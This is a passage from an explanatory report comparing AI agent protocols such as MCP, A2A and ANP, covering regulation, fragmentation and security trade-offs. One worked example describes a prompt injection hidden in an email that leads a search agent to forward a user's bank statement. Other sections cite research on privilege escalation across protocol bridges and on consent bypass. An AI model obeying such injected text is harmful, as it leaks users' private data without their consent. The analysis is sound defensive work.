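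A requirement that named MCP without naming a version would avoid the delay, but every change to MCP would then automatically become law. Two Anthropic employees can veto those changes, and no voter, court or regulator can remove either employee. Wallsten and Oh Lam see a commercial version of this risk in agent identity, where several companies are offering NIST their own designs. Competitors would have to build against whichever design NIST picked, even if the standard was voluntary.

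The Cyber Resilience Act takes a middle course by setting the required outcomes in law and leaving European standards bodies to write detailed standards for meeting them. Authorities presume that a company complies if it follows a recognised standard. A company with a better method may use it instead if it can show that the method works. MCP's specification does not count as a recognised standard because it comes from outside the recognised European bodies, but a European standard could draw on a particular dated version of it.

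Naming a protocol in law makes more sense in a closed system, such as Brazil's open banking, where the authorities know every participant and can require all of them to upgrade. The agent ecosystem is open, with tens of thousands of servers and high turnover among them. For now, governments would do better to require security outcomes from any company that gives agents access to private accounts, whether its server runs on the customer's laptop or in its own data centre. Protocol names would fit better in standards and purchasing contracts, where they are easier to replace.

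## Will agent protocols fragment, and would that weaken security?

A contract that requires MCP's login rules is useful only while suppliers use MCP. New agent protocols keep appearing, and if developers split among them, somebody would have to write, test and enforce each security rule separately for each protocol. So far, most developers have settled on MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for work between agents. They are much more divided over identity, consent and payments, where a mistake can expose a mailbox or a bank account.

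### Which protocols compete?

Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, quotes David Mooter, an analyst at Forrester, who calls the current rush a "land grab". The number of names exaggerates the rivalry, though. Three of the protocols that Branscombe lists share the abbreviation ACP: IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to code editors, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which handles shopping. They do different jobs. Sorting the protocols by job gives a better idea of where developers have to choose:

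| Job | Main protocols | Do they compete? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching tools and data | MCP | It has no protocol rival of similar size; some developers use command-line programs instead |
| Passing work between agents | A2A, ANP, AGNTCY | A2A and ANP overlap; AGNTCY's messaging layer can complement A2A |
| Finding agents and tools | A2A's agent cards, Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), AGNTCY, AID | Partly |
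| Proving identity and permission | OAuth, Web Bot Auth, Visa's TAP, the Personal Agent Protocol, PACT | The Personal Agent Protocol and PACT do; most of the others answer different questions |
| Showing an interface to the user | MCP Apps, AG-UI, A2UI | Partly; AG-UI keeps an app and an agent in step, while A2UI describes what to draw |
| Shopping and paying | Agentic Commerce Protocol, Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), AP2 | The two commerce protocols do; AP2 covers payment authorisation and can work with UCP |

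*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared downloads, code activity and GitHub stars as of 19 November. It found that tool access and agent communication had largely converged on MCP and A2A, but identity and delegation had many competing approaches and no clear winner. The most downloaded identity project, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, shows which agent is making a request, but not whom the agent acts for or what that person allowed. Edwards runs two companies that work on identity, so he has a commercial reason to stress this gap, but others see it too. *Agent authorization, on the record* (Brennenstuhl) maps 41 specifications behind agent authorization. Many of them build on one another, so a developer has a lot to combine correctly, rather than 41 rivals to choose from.

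Customer consent is the clearest recent case of two groups working on the same problem. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, lead the Personal Agent Protocol, according to クラウド Watch's *乱立するエージェント標準の本命になれるか MetaとSierraが主導する「Personal Agent Protocol」* (2026). The protocol lets a business check whether, and to what extent, a customer has allowed an agent to act on the customer's account. Decagon, which also makes customer-service agents, launched PACT for much the same purpose on the same day, according to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026). Even that site, which explains the Personal Agent Protocol, predicts that some of these projects will merge or fade.

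In shopping, OpenAI and Stripe back the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Google backs the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). Solenya says that under OpenAI's protocol, a shop supplies a product list and a checkout service, and ChatGPT displays the checkout. UCP lets an agent find a shop's products, fill a cart, pay and follow the order. A shop that wants customers from both ChatGPT and Google's assistant may have to support both protocols. Fintech Brain Food's *the agentic payments map* rates commerce protocols as the most mature part of agent payments, but Rijo's *Explaining UCP* (2026) reported that only 26 sites had adopted UCP. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants against waiting for one protocol to win, because probably none will.

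### Other ways to divide

Developers who choose the same protocol can still find that their software doesn't work together, probably most often because they use different versions. According to Ghumare, A2A 1.0 broke every program that read version 0.3 messages. A task's "working" state, for instance, became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", which an old client doesn't recognise. The new SDKs include a mode for communicating with old agents, but the JavaScript SDK did not reach 1.0 until 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was final. MCP made a similar break that month. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, explain that a client no longer opens a session before making requests. Each request now includes its protocol version, so the server can identify the version the client expects, but this does not make an old server compatible with it.

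Private extensions can divide even developers who use the same version. An A2A extension may add "new data, requirements, RPC methods, and state machines", according to the description quoted in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026). If a large company's agents required its own extension, they could reject an agent that fully follows the core specification. There is little evidence that this is happening yet. The four official examples the paper lists, including one for tracing requests, are public. MCP also offers an encouraging precedent. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside apps in October 2025, it used its own fields to attach visual interfaces to MCP tools. It then worked with Anthropic on MCP Apps, the shared extension for the same purpose.

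Directories divide the ecosystem where users look for tools, because approval by OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft does not count with the other two. ARD, a discovery protocol launched this summer, could make such directories easier to search together. People from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face wrote it, but the list of contributors does not include Anthropic or OpenAI, which run two of the main directories. Branscombe points out that control over how agents find services can influence which services they find. *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026), published by Agent Community, which maintains the rival AID, concluded in April that discovery had not settled on one protocol.

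National standards are the most serious potential cause of fragmentation, but so far the one with the least evidence behind it. Chinese developers have designed their own protocols, including ANP, and researchers in Beijing have proposed a set called the Agent Collaboration Protocols, which covers registration, discovery, interaction and tools. But ANP identifies agents with a W3C standard, and Huawei already uses A2A on its phones. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Tsinghua University, would add identity checks and signed records to MCP, A2A and ANP without replacing any of them. The ITU's work would divide protocols along national lines only if some governments wrote its recommendations into law and others did not.

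Wireless networking shows what such a border could look like. In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security standard. The encryption method was secret, and foreign manufacturers could get it only by working with approved Chinese companies. China suspended the requirement in 2004 after American objections, but did not publish the method until 2006, so outside researchers could not check it for flaws before then. A country that required its own agent identity system could cause the same problem, even if every agent there still used MCP for tools.

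### One foundation, two protocols

The strongest signs of convergence are A2A's move to the foundation that hosts MCP and IBM's decision a year earlier to merge its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a stack of complementary layers rather than a set of competing protocols. Seven of its eight authors work for Microsoft, which helps govern the foundation and supports both protocols. The paper's description fits MCP and A2A well but leaves out most of the problems with payments and consent.

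Sharing a foundation doesn't make two protocols compatible. A program that supports only MCP still can't hand a task to an A2A agent, and each protocol has its own message format, SDKs and release schedule. Their functions also overlap more than they used to. A2A is built around tasks that may take hours, and MCP's July release now has an official extension called Tasks for long-running work. Because the two kinds of task follow different rules, software that translates between the protocols could mishandle them.

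Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, asks whose token a request carries when it reaches the mail server or database, a question the merger leaves open. The foundation hosts agentgateway, a project that could help because it can route traffic between agents and tools and exchange one token for another. An organisation still has to install it and configure it correctly.

Techzine reports that Google compares its approach to Android. The comparison is awkward for security. Android gave phone makers a common system, but each maker had to pass on Google's security fixes, so for years many phones received them months late or never.

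### A task that crosses from A2A into MCP

Suppose the office worker has given the assistant read-only access to the mailbox. The employer also runs a search agent, which has its own account at the mail company and permission to read and send mail for all staff. The worker asks whether the landlord has replied about the lease.

1. The assistant fetches the search agent's card, checks its signature and decides that it trusts the agent's owner.
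2. The assistant sends the search agent an A2A message: "Find the landlord's reply about the lease." The token with the message proves that the assistant may use the search agent. It contains nothing about the mailbox or the read-only limit.
3. The search agent connects to the mail company's MCP server with its own token.
4. The server confirms that the token is valid, is meant for this server and permits reading. It runs `search_mail` and `read_message`.
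5. One of the emails contains hidden text telling the reader to forward the worker's latest bank statement. The search agent's model obeys and calls `send_mail`.
6. The server checks the token again. It permits sending, so the statement goes out.
7. The search agent reports the landlord's answer and marks the task completed.

No login has failed, and every message has the correct form. The assistant would have asked the worker before sending an email, but this call never passed through the assistant. *A2ABreak* (2026) traces the danger to a difference in trust, since a host controls its use of MCP servers, but an A2A agent is designed to hide from its caller what it does with data and credentials. Investigators would also have trouble afterwards, because the assistant's records show a successful search, the mail company's show an authorised agent sending mail, and, as Ghumare notes, developers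 have to instrument each layer separately.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern more systematically. The researchers turned protocol specifications into mathematical models and used a program to search for short sequences of steps that would violate a security condition. For MCP joined to A2A, the program found violations of seven of the nine conditions. In one sequence, a harmful tool result passed through the bridge between the protocols, and an A2A agent gained more authority than it was originally granted, with no complete record of the escalation. The researchers did not attack a live MCP–A2A system, and their results show that the specifications allow such failures but not how often they occur.

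There are at least two ways to protect the mailbox. A2A lets the search agent pause the task and ask for authorisation, and the assistant can pass that request to the worker. Alternatively, an authorization server could exchange the assistant's token for a read-only token that names both the worker and the search agent, so the mail server would refuse step 6. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a new identity protocol, objects that OAuth tokens don't record a chain of delegation. That is true of the ordinary tokens MCP uses, but an OAuth extension from 2020 can record one. Neither MCP's core rules nor A2A's require that extension.

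Fragmentation does not account for all of this. MCP and A2A do different jobs here, and the search agent would have had the same excessive permission if one protocol had carried both conversations. The results from Zheng's team support this. When they joined a protocol to another copy of itself, 7 of 11 conditions (64%) failed, compared with 23 of 32 (72%) when they joined different protocols. The difference means little because the researchers chose the conditions, but a single protocol would not have removed most of the failures.

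### What more branches would add

Rival identity systems would make the problem in this example worse, because a software bridge would have to translate permissions between them. If the worker consents to "reading mail until Friday" and the receiving system has no expiry date for that permission, the bridge must either refuse the request or drop the date. Customers would see a refusal as a fault, so a developer in a hurry may well drop the date. Four consent systems would create six pairs to translate between, each with its own mismatches. Zheng and colleagues found that no protocol they studied made anyone responsible for the security of these bridges.

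Attackers can also choose the protocol with weaker rules. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes how an operation that needs consent under one protocol can skip that step if a bridge sends it through a protocol without consent rules. If the mail company offered `send_mail` through both, attackers could avoid its consent page by using the second. On the web, researchers showed in 2016 that they could decrypt traffic protected by modern encryption if a server with the same key still accepted SSL 2.0, a broken version from 1995. About a third of HTTPS servers were vulnerable, although browsers had long stopped using SSL 2.0.

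Each branch also needs its own reviewers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *how does agentic commerce work* cites research from July that found 33 protocol vulnerabilities across three agent shopping platforms. The attacks exploited weak checks in the payment process and worked regardless of which model ran the agent. If the same few specialists must review three designs, each design gets less of their time, and lessons from one are not automatically applied to the others. The foundation wants security tests that span multiple protocols, which no single protocol's test suite now provides.

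Repairs spread unevenly for the same reason. A2A 1.0 set exact steps for signing and checking agent cards, but developers who waited for the finished JavaScript SDK got them months after the specification came out. The problem is more permanent for IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which Zheng and colleagues list as archived. Their tests of its last SDK found gaps in consent, record-keeping and credential handling. Merging the protocol into A2A was good for the ecosystem, but it did not fix systems that still run the old code.

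### Would a single protocol be safer?

In 2003 Daniel Geer and six other security specialists argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows was a danger because one flaw could affect nearly every office at once. A trade association that included Microsoft's competitors published their paper. MCP raises the same concern. Its TypeScript and Python SDKs have each been downloaded more than a billion times, and the dispute over launching local servers left the makers of many products to find their own remedies.

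To see when splitting would help, suppose 100 companies use agents and each of two protocols has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in any year, independent of the other.

| Arrangement | Chance that a flaw hits somebody | Chance that flaws hit everybody | Average number of companies hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 use one protocol | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| 50 use one protocol, 50 use another | 19% | 1% | 10 |
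| All 100 support both protocols | 19% | 19% | 19 |

Dividing companies between two protocols makes a disaster that hits all of them at once much rarer, but doesn't change the average harm. That would be useful, especially for hospitals or banks, which can't all be allowed to fail on the same day. But it works only if each company uses just one protocol, because a company that supports both is exposed to the flaws of both. PYMNTS's advice implies that shops should support both, and most makers of assistants would do so to reach every customer. The calculation also assumes that each protocol is reviewed as well as a single one would have been, which is optimistic.

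Rivals also give a protocol's steward a reason to improve it. *MCPはなぜ復権したのか* (Hiraoku, 2026) describes how some developers began to prefer command-line programs to MCP. Early MCP applications often loaded every tool description into the model at once, whereas an agent with a command line could look up instructions when it needed them and trim the output before reading it. Assistants can now load MCP tools as needed, and the July release removed the sessions that made remote servers awkward to run. Hiraoku credits changes like these with winning developers back.

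Those complaints were about cost and convenience, which developers notice every day. Competition is much less certain to improve security, since a customer usually can't tell which of two protocols leaks less. Command-line programs, the rival that pushed MCP to improve, may have been the less safe choice because they often run with all of the user's permissions. ANP is a better argument for keeping alternatives. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, its identity check was the only security-relevant control that a specification assigned to somebody and an SDK enforced. MCP and A2A could copy that check. But ANP failed on consent and record-keeping, so replacing MCP and A2A with it would remove some gaps and introduce others.

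Independent implementations of one protocol can provide much of the protection that Geer wanted. In 2014 the Heartbleed flaw let strangers read the memory of servers that used OpenSSL, a popular encryption library. Servers that used other libraries for the same protocol were safe, and browsers could connect to both kinds without a bridge. Independent MCP SDKs could limit the damage from a coding mistake in the same way. They would not help with a mistake in the specification, or with a risky design that every SDK copies, as happened with local launching. For permissions and consent, the case for one shared standard is much stronger than the case for variety, because any translation between protocols can lose a limit.
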